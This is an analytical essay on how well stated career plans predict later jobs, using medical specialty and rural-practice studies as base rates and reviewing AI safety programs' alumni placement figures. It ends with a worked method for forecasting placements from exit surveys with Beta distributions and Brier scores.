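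The categories used for the plan and the outcome also have to be equally broad. In the Adelaide study, 27 of the 234 people were rural doctors under one official classification and 39 under another. The survey's category of regional, rural or remote locations also appears to have included inner regional cities of up to 100,000 people, whereas both classifications, as the researchers applied them, grouped inner regional centers with metropolitan areas. If so, a student who hoped to work in such a city and did would have been counted among the 76% who didn't follow through. The same artificial gap would appear if an exit survey asked about "AI safety" and the follow-up counted only technical research jobs.

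### People who arrive without having planned to

Goldacre and colleagues found that early plans were most reliable for general practice, but that only half of the doctors who became general practitioners had planned to. In year 1, 772 of the 1993 and 1996 graduates made it their only first choice, and 634 of them (82%) became general practitioners. If those 634 were half of the total, about as many came from the roughly 2,700 doctors who had wanted something else or were undecided, which is nearly a quarter of that group.

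As with Juster's car buyers, people who did not plan to enter a field can make up much of it, even when each person's chance of entering is small. In the anesthesia study, 3.1% of the 7,599 doctors who had not chosen the specialty in year 1 later worked in it. These 238 doctors were about a third of the study's anesthetists. Of the 620 doctors who had wanted only anesthesia, 374 became anesthetists.

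Many doctors who enter a specialty they had not planned on had planned on a related one. Of 108 neurologists, 61 had not named neurology in year 1, even as a second or third choice. But 40 of those 61 had named another hospital physician specialty, and these specialties share much of their early training with neurology. A year 1 survey question about hospital medicine would therefore have identified most of the 61, whom a question about neurology alone would have missed.

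Surgery is the exception, as only 6% of surgeons had not mentioned it at all in year 1, and by year 5 the figure was about 2%. Supply and demand probably explain the difference. In Britain about 20% of new graduates wanted to be surgeons, but only about 10% of doctors in permanent posts were surgeons, so surgical departments could fill their places with people who had wanted to be surgeons all along. General practice had more places than people who strongly wanted them, and 48% of the doctors who chose a hospital specialty in year 1 and later changed their choice went into general practice. Goldacre and colleagues found no clear pattern in moves between the hospital specialties beyond the number of posts in each.

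*Predictors of rural medical practice in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), a national study, linked surveys of medical students to workforce records. According to Academic Jobs' *Predictors of Rural Medical Practice*, the study covered 3,291 people who graduated between 2011 and 2019, and 133 of them (4%) were working in rural areas at least three years later. Only 34% of those rural doctors had intended to work in rural areas when they entered medical school. The lead author, Katelyn Costello, told the University of Otago that students with rural backgrounds or early rural intentions "shouldn't be the sole focus" of recruitment.

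In the Adelaide study, by contrast, 24 of the 27 rural doctors had said they wanted rural work. The two results are compatible. The New Zealand students stated their intentions at the start of medical school, and many had years to change their minds, some during long rural placements. The Adelaide students answered after their placement. They had also chosen to spend a year in the country, so the sample left out doctors who reached rural practice another way. A program that surveys only its own participants will underestimate how many people enter its field without a plan, because most of those people never took part.

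AI safety resembles surgery in having many applicants for each post, so employers could probably fill their jobs with people who have wanted them for years. Yet some posts stay empty, as in general practice, and employers may prefer an experienced engineer or policy official who never planned to enter the field to a recent fellow who did. If a program follows up only the graduates who said "yes" on the exit survey, it will miss any who said "no" and came back later, and it won't know how many there were.

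### Base rates, and which of them fit

The table lists the cases in which researchers recorded both the plan and the later career. It also includes two short programs whose results cover all graduates, whatever they had planned. "Arrivals without a plan" is the share of people in the career who had not named it when asked about their plans.

| Career and study | Asked, then checked | Planners who got there | Others who got there | Arrivals without a plan | Resemblance to a short program in a small, growing field |
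|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK general practice, Goldacre and colleagues | Year 1, year 10 | 82% | About 23% | About half | Poor |
| UK surgery, Goldacre and colleagues | Year 1, year 7 or 10 | 60% | 0.9% | 6% | Fair |
| UK ophthalmology, *Career choices for ophthalmology* | Year 1, year 7 or 10 | 64% | 0.5% | 35% | Fair |
| UK anesthesia, *Aspirations to become an anaesthetist* | Year 1, year 10 | 60% | 3% | About 35% | Poor |
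| UK neurology, Barat and colleagues | Year 1, year 10 | 39% | – | 56% | Fair |
| Rural practice in South Australia, Williams and colleagues | After placement, 1–6 years after graduation | 24% | 2% | 11% | Good |
| Rural practice in New Zealand, Academic Jobs | Start of medical school, 3 or more years after graduation | – | – | 66% | Fair |
| Rural work in Indiana, Bruno and colleagues | End of program, 1 year later | 25% of all graduates | – | – | Good |
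| Graduate school after a UCLA summer program, *Bruins-in-Genomics* | Checked after college | 75% of all graduates traced | – | – | Mixed |

The British figures are probably higher than a bootcamp should expect. Those doctors had already earned medical degrees and were working in hospitals, and any who gave up on surgery still had to choose another specialty. Someone finishing a bootcamp can keep their old job, which is the easiest alternative. Surgery and neurology are useful comparisons mainly because they are competitive, as AI safety is, whereas general practice had room for almost anyone qualified who wanted it.

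The two rural programs have more in common with an AI safety program. Their students volunteered, their organizers hoped to send people into a part of the profession that few enter, and the graduates had comfortable alternatives. However, rural employers were short of doctors, so 24% should be too high for a field with hundreds of applicants for each post. But many of the Adelaide graduates had not finished training, and more of them may move to the country later, which would make 24% too low. The UCLA program is the most similar in length, but graduate schools admit large numbers of students, so its 75% is weak evidence of the chances of getting one of a few dozen jobs.

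These figures also all come from established professions, where the number of posts usually changes slowly. Among doctors who wanted only surgery in year 1, 59% of those who qualified between 1974 and 1993 became surgeons, as did 62% of those who qualified between 1996 and 2000. Medicine may be less steady now, since competition for specialist training has become intense in recent years, according to *Specialty choices among UK medical students* (2025). In AI safety, the numbers of jobs and applicants are both changing quickly. If jobs grow faster than applicants, a plan stated this year will be easier to carry out than the same plan was last year, and if applicants grow faster, it will be harder.

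## What AI safety programs have recorded about their alumni

AI safety has no register like the one for doctors, so several programs have surveyed their alumni or looked them up one at a time. The share they found working in the field ranges from about a third to 90%, but these percentages are hard to compare because some cover everyone who got a place, while others cover only people who answered a survey or who mention the program on LinkedIn.

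Few of the counts begin with what the alumni had planned to do. The largest that does comes from an introductory course.

### BlueDot Impact's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact, which teaches free online courses on the risks of AI, received 450 applications in 2022 for a course on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. It offered places to 342 people. The application form asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. In early 2024, BlueDot searched each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. It also sent alumni a survey.

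BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 (5%) already worked on AI safety when they got their places, and that 123 (36%) worked on it more or less full-time in 2024. It then checked the applications of the 105 newcomers. Of these, 85 had wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had intended to do something else or hadn't planned a career.

This record is better than most because the denominator includes people who dropped out in the second week, and BlueDot didn't have to rely on who answered its survey. Of the 105 newcomers, 20 (19%) arrived without a plan, a lower share than among British anesthetists but higher than among the rural doctors from Adelaide.

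It doesn't show what share of the people who wanted to work in AI safety ended up doing so, because BlueDot hasn't published how many such people there were. Let N be the number who said they wanted to enter the field, among the 324 who weren't in it yet. Then

share of interested people who followed through = 85 / N

share of the others who entered the field anyway = 20 / (324 − N)

N could be anything from 85 to 304, and the conclusion depends on it entirely:

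| If this many had stated an interest | Interested people who entered the field | Others who entered the field |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 9% |
| 150 | 57% | 11% |
| 200 | 43% | 16% |
| 262 | 32% | 32% |
| 300 | 28% | 83% |

If 100 people were interested, stated interest was an excellent guide to who entered the field. If 262 were, it was worthless, because both groups entered at the same rate. The last row is hard to believe, but the published numbers don't rule it out.

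BlueDot could settle the matter by reading the other 219 applications the way it read the 105. The result would still measure interest stated on an application form, where people have a reason to sound keen. BlueDot would also learn little about the course itself, because in 2022 it had no reliable record of who attended or did the reading.

### What MATS alumni reported in 2024

MATS takes much more experienced people. MATS reports that 72 alumni of its first four programs, the last of which was in summer 2023, answered its 2024 survey. That was a 46% response rate, so the four programs must have had about 157 alumni.

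Of the 72, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (control means preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to). Another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. MATS combines these groups and reports that 78% do alignment work. Its categories don't distinguish a researcher with a year's grant from one living on savings, or an internship from a permanent job, so the share with long-term paid work could be much lower.

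MATS also asked whether people had applied for a job since the program and got past the first round of interviews. Of the respondents, 54% had, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Because the question leaves out applicants who didn't get past the first round, these figures can't be used to estimate the chance that an application succeeds.

A few answers can change the survey's small percentages a lot. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, which is one person. The earlier figure had included two people from a later program and two who replied after data collection had closed. With the late replies added back, it would be 3 of 74, or 4%. A reader asked how many alumni had gone to work at the large AI companies in any role, which these percentages don't measure. Alumni on safety teams at those companies had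 mostly ticked "alignment/control," along with everyone at nonprofits.

In the survey's section on career plans, MATS asked alumni what they intended to do "for the foreseeable future" and told them to spend no more than five minutes on the answer. It published a selection of the replies but did not tally them. Some respondents had already settled their next step. One was about to join a team at Anthropic in June and pause a doctorate. Another planned to finish a research project and then decide whether to stay in technical research, which would be hard to check against a later career.

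These alumni had left the program between several months and about two years before they answered, so their answers aren't comparable with an exit survey. The answers would still be worth checking, because more than two years have since passed and MATS could now compare each one with the person's present job.

### Sixteen plans and eighteen outcomes

MATS made such a comparison once, for a small group. After the ten-week main program, some scholars stay on for a four-month extension to finish their research. In 2024, 50 applied and 36 were accepted, each with a mentor's endorsement and funding they had found themselves. Near the end of the extension, 16 of them, mostly based in London, filled in a survey about their career plans. About five months after it ended, 18 answered a second survey or gave an interview.

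According to MATS, 11 of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety by then, 4 (22%) were doing some safety work, and 3 (17%) had no job. "Working" here includes independent research, which six people were doing, and doctoral programs, which had four. Only about three had joined established organizations, and one had co-founded a new one. Counting only jobs at organizations would put the rate closer to 20% than 61%.

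For the people whose plans and outcomes it knew, MATS reported the following:

| Plan near the end of the extension | Situation about five months afterward |
|---|---|
| Start an organization | One person had done so |
| Begin or continue a doctorate | Two people had done so |
| Join a safety organization | One had got a job at one, and at least one was unemployed |
| Join a frontier lab | No clear successes. Several had tried, and at least one was unemployed |

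That makes four clear matches. MATS doesn't report how many people answered both surveys, but at most 16 did, so at least a quarter of them had done what they planned. MATS describes exact matches with a first or second choice as "relatively rare." One person did get a technical job at a frontier lab, though not in safety.

Most of these people were in the field, but few were in the jobs they had named, much like the doctors who had chosen neurology. An exit survey of the MATS scholars would have looked fairly accurate if it had covered only whether they planned to work in AI safety. It would have looked much less accurate about the kind of employer they expected to have, mainly because so many were aiming at a handful of companies.

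The scholars seem to have known that their plans were uncertain. Their median rating of their own certainty was 6.5 out of 10, and about half gave a rating between 3 and 6. Many worried about the small number of jobs or about employers who wanted three to five years of engineering experience. MATS doesn't report whether the more certain scholars did better, and a comparison among 16 people wouldn't mean much.

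Five months is also early to measure outcomes. In a reply to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, MATS said its most important results, including senior jobs and new organizations, usually take 6 to 18 months. Some of the people in the last row of the table may have joined a frontier lab since then.

### An unsigned analysis of a later survey

A website about how MATS chose its 2026 fellows includes results from a MATS alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025. It reports 123 respondents and analyzes responses from 106 of them. Whoever wrote it seems to have had access to application records, but the page is unsigned and its numbers are inconsistent.

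Its table gives the share of respondents in each cohort at an AI safety organization and the share at a frontier lab. The totals across all cohorts are 101 of 106 people (95%) at safety organizations and 86 (81%) at frontier labs. These figures can both be right only if most respondents were counted in both categories. The table also puts all four respondents from the 2024 extension at frontier labs, although MATS had found no clear case of anyone in that group who planned such a move and achieved it. That could have changed in a year, but a mistake in classifying employers seems more likely.

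The commentary on the page also contradicts the table. It gives the share at safety organizations as 50–80% or more, while the table shows 83–100%. It lists connections and a stronger resume as the benefits alumni mentioned most, but more alumni mentioned research or technical skills (32) than a stronger resume (30) or connections (24). The author warns that the people who replied were probably the more successful ones. Funders shouldn't use the analysis's placement rates until someone at MATS signs it and explains the employer figures.

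Better evidence may exist. MATS says it is working on an updated impact analysis, and that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety programs, has done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and kept them private.

### Looking people up

Searching alumni's public profiles doesn't depend on who replies to a survey, but it has other weaknesses. The most careful published example is an assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts people mostly new to the field into project teams for a few weeks under a research mentor. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, a firm whose directors are alumni of the camp. Holton and Yagudin published it in January 2024 and disclosed the connection.

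Their survey drew only 24 replies, about 10% of everyone who had ever taken part. They therefore also traced the publications of 101 people from three earlier camps, all of which ran online:

| Result | People | Share of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Had published on AI or AI safety at some point | 48 | 48% |
| Had first published after the camp, not counting the camp project | 21 | 21% |
| Were also new to research in AI and related fields, and plausibly changed direction | 8 | 8% |

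By contrast, 17 of the 24 survey respondents (71%) said they worked on AI safety or had side projects in it. Part of the difference is that the survey counted side projects, which are easier to have than publications. Alumni who had left the field also had less reason to respond. If AI Safety Camp had published only its survey, it would have looked about as successful as a selective fellowship.

Publications are a crude measure of careers, because someone who takes a job in government or builds software for a safety team may never publish, and a student can write one workshop paper and move on to something else. Holton and Yagudin also didn't compare careers with earlier plans. Eight of their survey respondents had already begun moving into AI safety before the camp, but that describes what they were doing at the time rather than what they planned.

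Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on the largest collection, 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS and several in AI policy. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The post came out after the summer of 2025, though Thomas-Walters dates it to January 2024. That date is too early, because Clay found 218 people from MATS alone, and MATS had only about 157 alumni at the end of 2023.

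Clay calls the 80% figure directional, which is fair because he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment. He told a reader that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and had been "eyeballing it a bit." Some of the 647 people were still in their fellowships. He also estimates that he found only a third to a half of all alumni, because the rest don't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. A reader suspected that people who had left the field were the most likely to omit it.

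The alumni Clay couldn't find are probably working in AI safety less often than the 647 he found. If those 647 are between a third and a half of the total, the nine fellowships have had about 1,300 to 1,900 participants. If 80% of all participants worked in AI safety, that would be about 1,000 to 1,550 people. Yet *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the whole field, including people who had never done a fellowship, at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. That estimate may be too low, and Clay was probably counting some journalists and policy staff whom it left out.

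Clay's figures on repeat fellowships are more reliable, since compiling them doesn't require judging what counts as safety work. Of the 647 alumni, 72 (11%) did another fellowship afterward and 80 (12%) had done one before. At ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, 20% went on to another, compared with 7% at MATS. A follow-up soon after ERA would therefore find quite a few people still in training.

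These overlaps also mean that adding up the safety jobs that different programs report could count some people twice. Clay found 13 people who had done both MATS and SPAR, 9 who had done MATS and AI Safety Camp, and 7 who had done MATS and ARENA.

SPAR's parent organization, Kairos (2026), identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after SPAR or another of its programs. An AI agent searched for everyone in Kairos's records, and staff checked each match by hand. They counted a job only if they considered the employer committed to the mission, which they call a relatively high bar. The number is probably a reliable minimum, because anyone the agent missed could only raise it.

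Kairos doesn't say how many people went through the programs, so the count of 80 can't be turned into a placement rate. SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 people in a single 2026 round. If 1,000 people had gone through the programs by the time of the count, 80 would be 8% of them, and if 500 had, it would be 16%. Neither would be a bad result for programs that take many students early in their careers, but a funder can't tell which is closer to the actual rate.

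Kairos used to think that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start doing useful work, and it now estimates five to nine months. This estimate covers only about the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top third of participants in its program for university organizers, so a program that followed up with everyone after nine months would be too early for most of them.

### Percentages in recruitment posts and funding appeals

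Thomas-Walters found in her audit that the highest figures come from documents meant to attract applicants or donors. She also found that programs that publish full reports, such as MATS and ARENA, give lower figures in them, along with the limitations. Only two of the 17 programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and some gave different placement rates in different places.

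LASR Labs, a London program in which small teams each write a research paper, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security." That figure could include someone who did a three-month contract and then left. LASR recommends the program to people who want to join a technical safety team within a year, so participants have usually made their career plan before they apply. Each cohort has 12 to 16 people, so one more person who fails to find such a job lowers its rate by six to eight percentage points.

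MATS advertises that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. One recruitment post gives this figure after a sentence about the program's 446 fellows, so a reader would naturally assume it covers all of them. Another announcement limits it to alumni who graduated before 2025. Leaving out recent graduates is reasonable, since they have had less time to find work, but MATS should state the limit whenever it gives the figure.

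The Talos fellowship, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy, gives a more precise figure. A donation appeal that Thomas-Walters cites puts its rate at 58 of 83 alumni, or 70%. Because the fellowship can include a placement of four to six months at a think tank or similar organization, a count taken soon after the fellowship ends could include people whose hosts had merely kept them on for a while. In an earlier appeal, when it had 66 graduates, Talos Network set a goal of graduating more than 400 people by 2030 and moving more than 200 of them into AI policy careers. That is about half, so either the organizers were being cautious or they expected later cohorts to be harder to place.

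BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course." BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role on the page. It has more than 10,000 alumni, so if the rate applied to all of them, over 2,500 would have found such roles within six months. On the same page, BlueDot says only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. Either the 25% comes from a smaller group of graduates or the roles include much more than jobs in AI safety. BlueDot's count for 2022 is far more useful because it specifies the course, date and denominator.

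Still, for selective fellowships, a survey, a search of public profiles and Talos's own count all found between 70% and 80% of alumni in AI safety, and LASR claims a higher share. The true figures may be lower, because the survey and the search probably miss people who left, and the count of the extension depends heavily on whether independent research is included. But it would be surprising if only a small minority of these alumni worked in AI safety. They are therefore in the field far more often than the Adelaide and Indiana students were in rural practice. This is to be expected, as many of them had research experience and some already worked on AI safety before they started. Only BlueDot's 2022 count separately reports how many people were in the field at the start.

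### What the totals reveal about plans

If nearly everyone in a program plans to enter the field, researchers can estimate how many follow through without matching each person's plan to their later career. Suppose 95% of a fellowship's participants plan to work in AI safety, and 80% of all participants later do. If everyone in that 80% had planned to, then 80/95, or 84%, of those with such plans followed through. If the 80% includes all of the 5% who had other plans, then the rate is 75/95, or 79%. The actual rate is between these two figures.

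This calculation works because so few people have other plans. An introductory course like BlueDot's may have many such people, which is why the same calculation gave a range from 28% to 100% there.

The calculation still leaves out what an exit survey is supposed to add. If 82% of people who said "yes" entered the field, a funder would want to know whether those who said "no" did so less often, and whether someone who put their chance at 90% did better than someone who put it at 40%. Only records that link each person's answer to the same person's career can show that. These are the records that come closest:

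| Record | Plans | Careers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | Application forms of all 342 | 123 people in the field after two years | How many of the other 219 had wanted to enter it |
| MATS, 2024 extension | 16 surveys near the end | 18 replies after about five months | How many people answered both, and what the rest did |
| MATS, 2024 survey | Free-text plans of alumni | Work at the time of the same survey | What they did next |
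| ARENA, 2024 to mid-2026 | Exit surveys of 143 people | Jobs and hiring processes on the last day | Everything since |

After reading the audit, ML4Good, which runs bootcamps in several countries, published an impact assessment that it had previously used to apply for funding. ML4Good says it chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, reported the response rate, and tried to estimate results for people who hadn't replied. Few other programs have done any of these things. ML4Good hasn't compared its alumni with rejected applicants but intends to do so with its next cohort.

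University groups and career advisers mostly count successes. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 15 members of the student group took up AI safety roles that academic year, and describes this as an outlier. Groups are more likely to write about such a year than about an ordinary one, so the figure is a poor base rate for other universities. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has described 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. A funder can learn something about the employers from these cases, but not how many of the people 80,000 Hours advised carried out their plans. In 2023 ERA published a selection of its alumni's careers to help potential applicants, and said it wasn't offering them as proof of impact.

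AI safety programs could copy a step taken by Climatebase, a fellowship that trains people for work on climate change. Climatebase (2026) found that only about half of its fellows join mainly to get a new job, while others want to meet people, learn or work on a start-up. Its first report on careers therefore concentrates on the fellows who wanted a new job, much as CIRR's rules do for bootcamps. Climatebase says fellows are twice as likely to work in climate or sustainability after the fellowship as before. If it published the same figure for the other fellows, readers could see how much the stated goal had mattered.

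ARENA is in the best position to go further. It has exit survey answers from 143 people but doesn't appear to have published any later follow-up of them. The first of them finished in the fall of 2024, so they have had two years to find work. If ARENA looked up all 143 and sorted them by their answers on the last day, it would have a larger comparison of plans and careers than any AI safety program has published. It could also see whether the people who were already applying did better than those who only planned to.

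## Turning stated plans into a forecast

In an afternoon, someone with this month's exit surveys can produce a usable estimate for a funder of how many participants will have jobs in a year. The estimate should start from earlier participants' outcomes and use the new answers to adjust it. The share who say they expect to have a job is a poor starting point, because Manski's bounds leave a range 50 percentage points wide even when everyone predicts as well as possible.

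In a hypothetical example, 28 of the 30 people who finish an AI safety bootcamp say they plan to work in the field. The organizers want to predict how many will hold a full-time safety job a year later.

### From a base rate to a range

The first step is to choose a base rate. The best source is the program's own earlier cohorts, counting everyone who finished and using the same definition of a job and the same deadline as the forecast. The organizers traced all 60 graduates of their last two bootcamps and found 15 in safety jobs after a year, or 25%. A program without such records can use a rate from a comparable career, such as the 24% of Adelaide students who wanted rural work and were doing it, and give it less weight.

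Nearly all of the 60 earlier graduates had also said they planned to work in the field. The 25% rate therefore already applies to people with that plan, and the 28 new "yes" answers are no reason to raise it.

Step two is to adjust for signs stronger than intention. The organizers sort both groups by the furthest stage each person had reached on the last day, leaving out anyone whose job was settled before the program began:

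| Furthest stage on the last day | Earlier graduates | In a safety job a year later | New cohort | Expected jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview or offer | 10 | 6 (60%) | 8 | 4.8 |
| Application sent, no interview | 20 | 5 (25%) | 12 | 3.0 |
| No application yet | 30 | 4 (13%) | 10 | 1.3 |
| Total | 60 | 15 (25%) | 30 | 9.1 |

The forecast rises from 25% to about 30% because more of the new cohort have reached interviews. The rates for each stage are rough because 6 out of 10 could easily have been 4 or 8.

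The table has a single row for people who have applied without getting an interview, whether they sent 3 applications or 40. *Job Search and Employment Success* (van Hooft, Kammeyer-Mueller and colleagues, 2021) combined 378 samples of job seekers, with 165,933 people in total. Search intensity correlated only .23 with the number of interviews people got, .14 with the number of offers and .19 with having a job. The last correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in who had a job. Search quality looked more promising as a predictor, so an organizer may learn more from reading a participant's applications than from counting them.

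Step three is to state a range for the cohort's true placement rate. A Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible rate is. Its two numbers work like counts of people already observed, the first for those who got jobs and the second for those who did not. Beta(6, 14) stands for 6 people who got jobs and 14 who did not, so its mean is 6/20, or 30%.

The organizers have records of 60 people but count them as 20, because those graduates looked for work in a different job market. The size of this discount is a judgment. With it, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 15% and 48%. (In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.05, 6, 14) and BETA.INV(0.95, 6, 14) give the two ends.) Counting all 60 would give a range of 21% to 40%, which is too narrow for a labor market where Codesmith's rate could drop by about 20 points in half a year.

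The number of people who get jobs is less certain than the rate, because it also depends on luck. Even if the true rate were 30%, 7 people in a cohort of 30 might get jobs, or 12 might. Allowing for both kinds of uncertainty, the organizers can tell the funder to expect about 9 jobs, and probably between 3 and 16. This range is wide, but it excludes anything close to 28.

### Updating after a year

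A year later the organizers trace all 30 people and find 15 in safety jobs. Under the forecast, the chance of 15 or more was about 9%, so the result is surprising but does not discredit the method.

To update, they add the 15 people with jobs to the first number and the 15 without to the second. Beta(6, 14) becomes Beta(21, 29), which has a mean of 21/50, or 42%. This is an average of the old forecast and the new result, weighted by the number of people behind each:

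(20 × 0.30 + 30 × 0.50) / 50 = 0.42

| | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Beta(6, 14) | Beta(21, 29) |
| Mean | 30% | 42% |
| 90% range for the true rate | 15% to 48% | 31% to 54% |
| Likely number of jobs among 30 people | 3 to 16 | 7 to 18 |

For a similar cohort next year, the organizers should forecast 42%, which is lower than the latest rate of 50% because some of that may have been luck. The range for the true rate is about a third narrower than before, but the range for the number of jobs is nearly as wide as it was, because better records don't reduce the luck involved in placing 30 people.

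If the job market seems to be changing, the organizers can also give this result less weight when they use it again. Halving both numbers gives Beta(10.5, 14.5), which keeps the mean at 42% but widens the range for the true rate to 26% to 58%.

### Participants, peers and outside forecasters

So far the procedure has not used participants' own estimates of their chances. As with the Duke students, these estimates are more useful for ranking participants by how likely they are to follow their plans than for predicting how many will do so.

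In 2000 the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning published a study in which students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity drive. In *The paradox of knowing*, Dunning (2013) reports that 83% said they would buy one but expected only 56% of their peers to, and that 43% did. Dunning's explanation is that people know circumstances get in the way of others' good intentions but think their own will prevail.

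A bootcamp can use this by adding one question to its exit survey: "Of the 30 people in this cohort, how many will have a full-time safety job in a year?" The average answer is a second forecast, and nobody has to admit to doubts about their own prospects. It may still be too high because, unlike buying a daffodil, getting a job depends on other people, and participants may all misjudge what employers want.

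The best comparison of forecasts about finding a job comes from *Predicting Re-Employment* (Van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023), a study of 1,158 people in Germany who had recently lost their jobs. Each person gave their percent chance of finding work within six months, and the researchers counted any answer above 50% as a prediction that the person would find a job. The employment agency's caseworkers had made their own predictions, and the researchers trained a machine learning model on administrative records to make a third set.

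| Forecaster | Share predicted to find a job | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Job seekers themselves | Almost 80% | 63.0% |
| Caseworkers | About 53% | 59.7% |
| Machine learning model | About 67% | 64.7% |

Just over 53% found a job. The caseworkers predicted the total almost exactly but were right about individuals slightly less often than the other forecasters. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. None of the forecasters did very well, since predicting a job for everyone would have been right about 53% of the time.

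Still, the job seekers knew things about themselves that weren't in the records. The model's predictions alone explained 8.4% of the variation in who found work, and adding the job seekers' predictions raised this to 13.0%. A program should therefore collect participants' estimates even if it has a good base rate.

The German results also suggest that having an outsider run the exit survey won't remove participants' optimism. An independent company did the interviews and promised confidentiality, and 48% of the job seekers still said they were 100% certain to find work.

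*Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects* (Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa, 2020) uses a national American survey to compare unemployed people's stated chance of finding an acceptable job within three months with whether they found one. Of those whose answers were in the lowest tenth, 18% found a job, compared with 72% in the highest tenth. People who gave low answers tended to be too pessimistic, and people who gave high ones too optimistic. On average, the actual chance of finding a job was about 5.9 percentage points higher for each 10-point increase in the stated chance.

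A program can use that slope to adjust its participants' estimates until it has measured its own:

adjusted chance = base rate + 0.59 × (stated chance − average stated chance)

If the base rate is 30% and participants put their chances at 56% on average, someone who says 80% gets an adjusted chance of 0.30 + 0.59 × 0.24, or about 44%. Someone who says 20% gets about 9%.

The adjustment should probably be stronger for people who have been searching for a long time. Among Americans unemployed for more than six months, a 10-point difference in stated chances of finding a job went with a difference of only about 2.4 points in actual chances. Mueller and colleagues also found that people don't lower their estimates as the months pass without a job, so a participant who has been applying for safety jobs for two years may be just as hopeful as one who started last week.

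Staff who have watched participants work may judge their prospects better than the participants do. Dunning cites a study in which supervisors and peers predicted trainee surgeons' final exam results better than the trainees did. Judgments made from an application are much weaker. The unsigned website about how MATS chose its 2026 fellows compares what MATS knew about earlier applicants with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Its page *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. (The page's summary gives the figure as less than 25%, but two of these are higher.) Applicants with high scores on a coding test were more likely to get in, but among fellows the scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings.

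Despite these weak results, the application scores may still have been useful for choosing fellows. In its summer 2026 round, MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants. When a program admits so few people, those who get in have similar scores, and small differences between high scores may predict little even if a low score is a bad sign. But an employment forecast covers only people who got in, so the weak results still matter for it. Mentors' ratings of work done during the program may predict later jobs better. Before using these ratings in a forecast, a program should compare past ratings with the jobs people later got.

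### Checking the stated probabilities

Mueller and Spinnewijn (2022), in *Expectations Data, Labor Market and Job Search*, point out that checking predictions for bias requires comparing them with results for the same people, outcome and period. If a program asks trainees to estimate their chance of getting a safety job within a year, it can't test those estimates by counting who has any job after six months.

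Suppose ten people in another invented cohort each estimated their chance of getting a safety job within a year, and the program's base rate was 30%. The first check is calibration, which requires that about 80% of the people who say 80% get jobs, and likewise for other percentages. The second is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a job counts as 1 and no job as 0. Lower scores are better.

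| Stated chance | People | Expected jobs | Actual jobs | Squared errors, stated chances | Squared errors, 30% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 3.2 | 2 | 2 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.36 | 2 × 0.49 + 2 × 0.09 = 1.16 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 | 1 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09 = 0.76 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 | 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 |
| Total | 10 | 5.6 | 3 | 2.44 | 2.10 |

Dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.244 for the participants and 0.210 for the simple rule of giving everyone the base rate, so the participants did worse than the rule. Their probabilities were too high, but those who gave higher ones did get jobs more often: half of those who said 80% got jobs, a quarter of those who said 50%, and none of those who said 20%. The formula above lowers 80%, 50% and 20% to about 44%, 26% and 9%, which improves the participants' score to 0.178, better than the simple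 rule's.

A Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score from a simple rule. Coefficient Giving scored 743 of its own predictions and got 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.250 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. In a program where 30% of people get jobs, 0.217 would be slightly worse than the 0.210 from predicting 30% for everyone. Coefficient Giving was reasonably well calibrated overall but overconfident when it was at least 90% sure, so even practiced forecasters should be wary of near-certainty.

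Ten people are also far too few to show whether the participants or the simple rule forecast better. If one more of the four who said 80% had found a job, the participants' score would have been 0.184 and the simple rule's 0.250, reversing the result. A program should combine data from several cohorts before deciding how much to trust its participants' forecasts. Funders can combine data from several programs, much as GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, reviewed 198 forecasts about its grants together.

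### How the forecast goes wrong

A change in the job market can push the result outside the range, because the calculation allows for uncertainty about the rate only by discounting old records. The organizers can count the open safety jobs on the day of each forecast and compare the number with those from earlier years. If there are half as many as when the previous graduates were looking, the organizers should lower the forecast and widen the range, even though there is no formula for how much.

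The forecast also fails if the program starts admitting different people. Suppose the bootcamp doubles in size, and in a typical group of 30, only 2 have had an interview by the last day, 8 have only applied and 20 have done neither. The original rates for each stage would then give 5.9 jobs (20%) instead of 9.1, although just as many people might say they plan to work in the field. The organizers should therefore repeat step two for every cohort rather than carry over last year's average.

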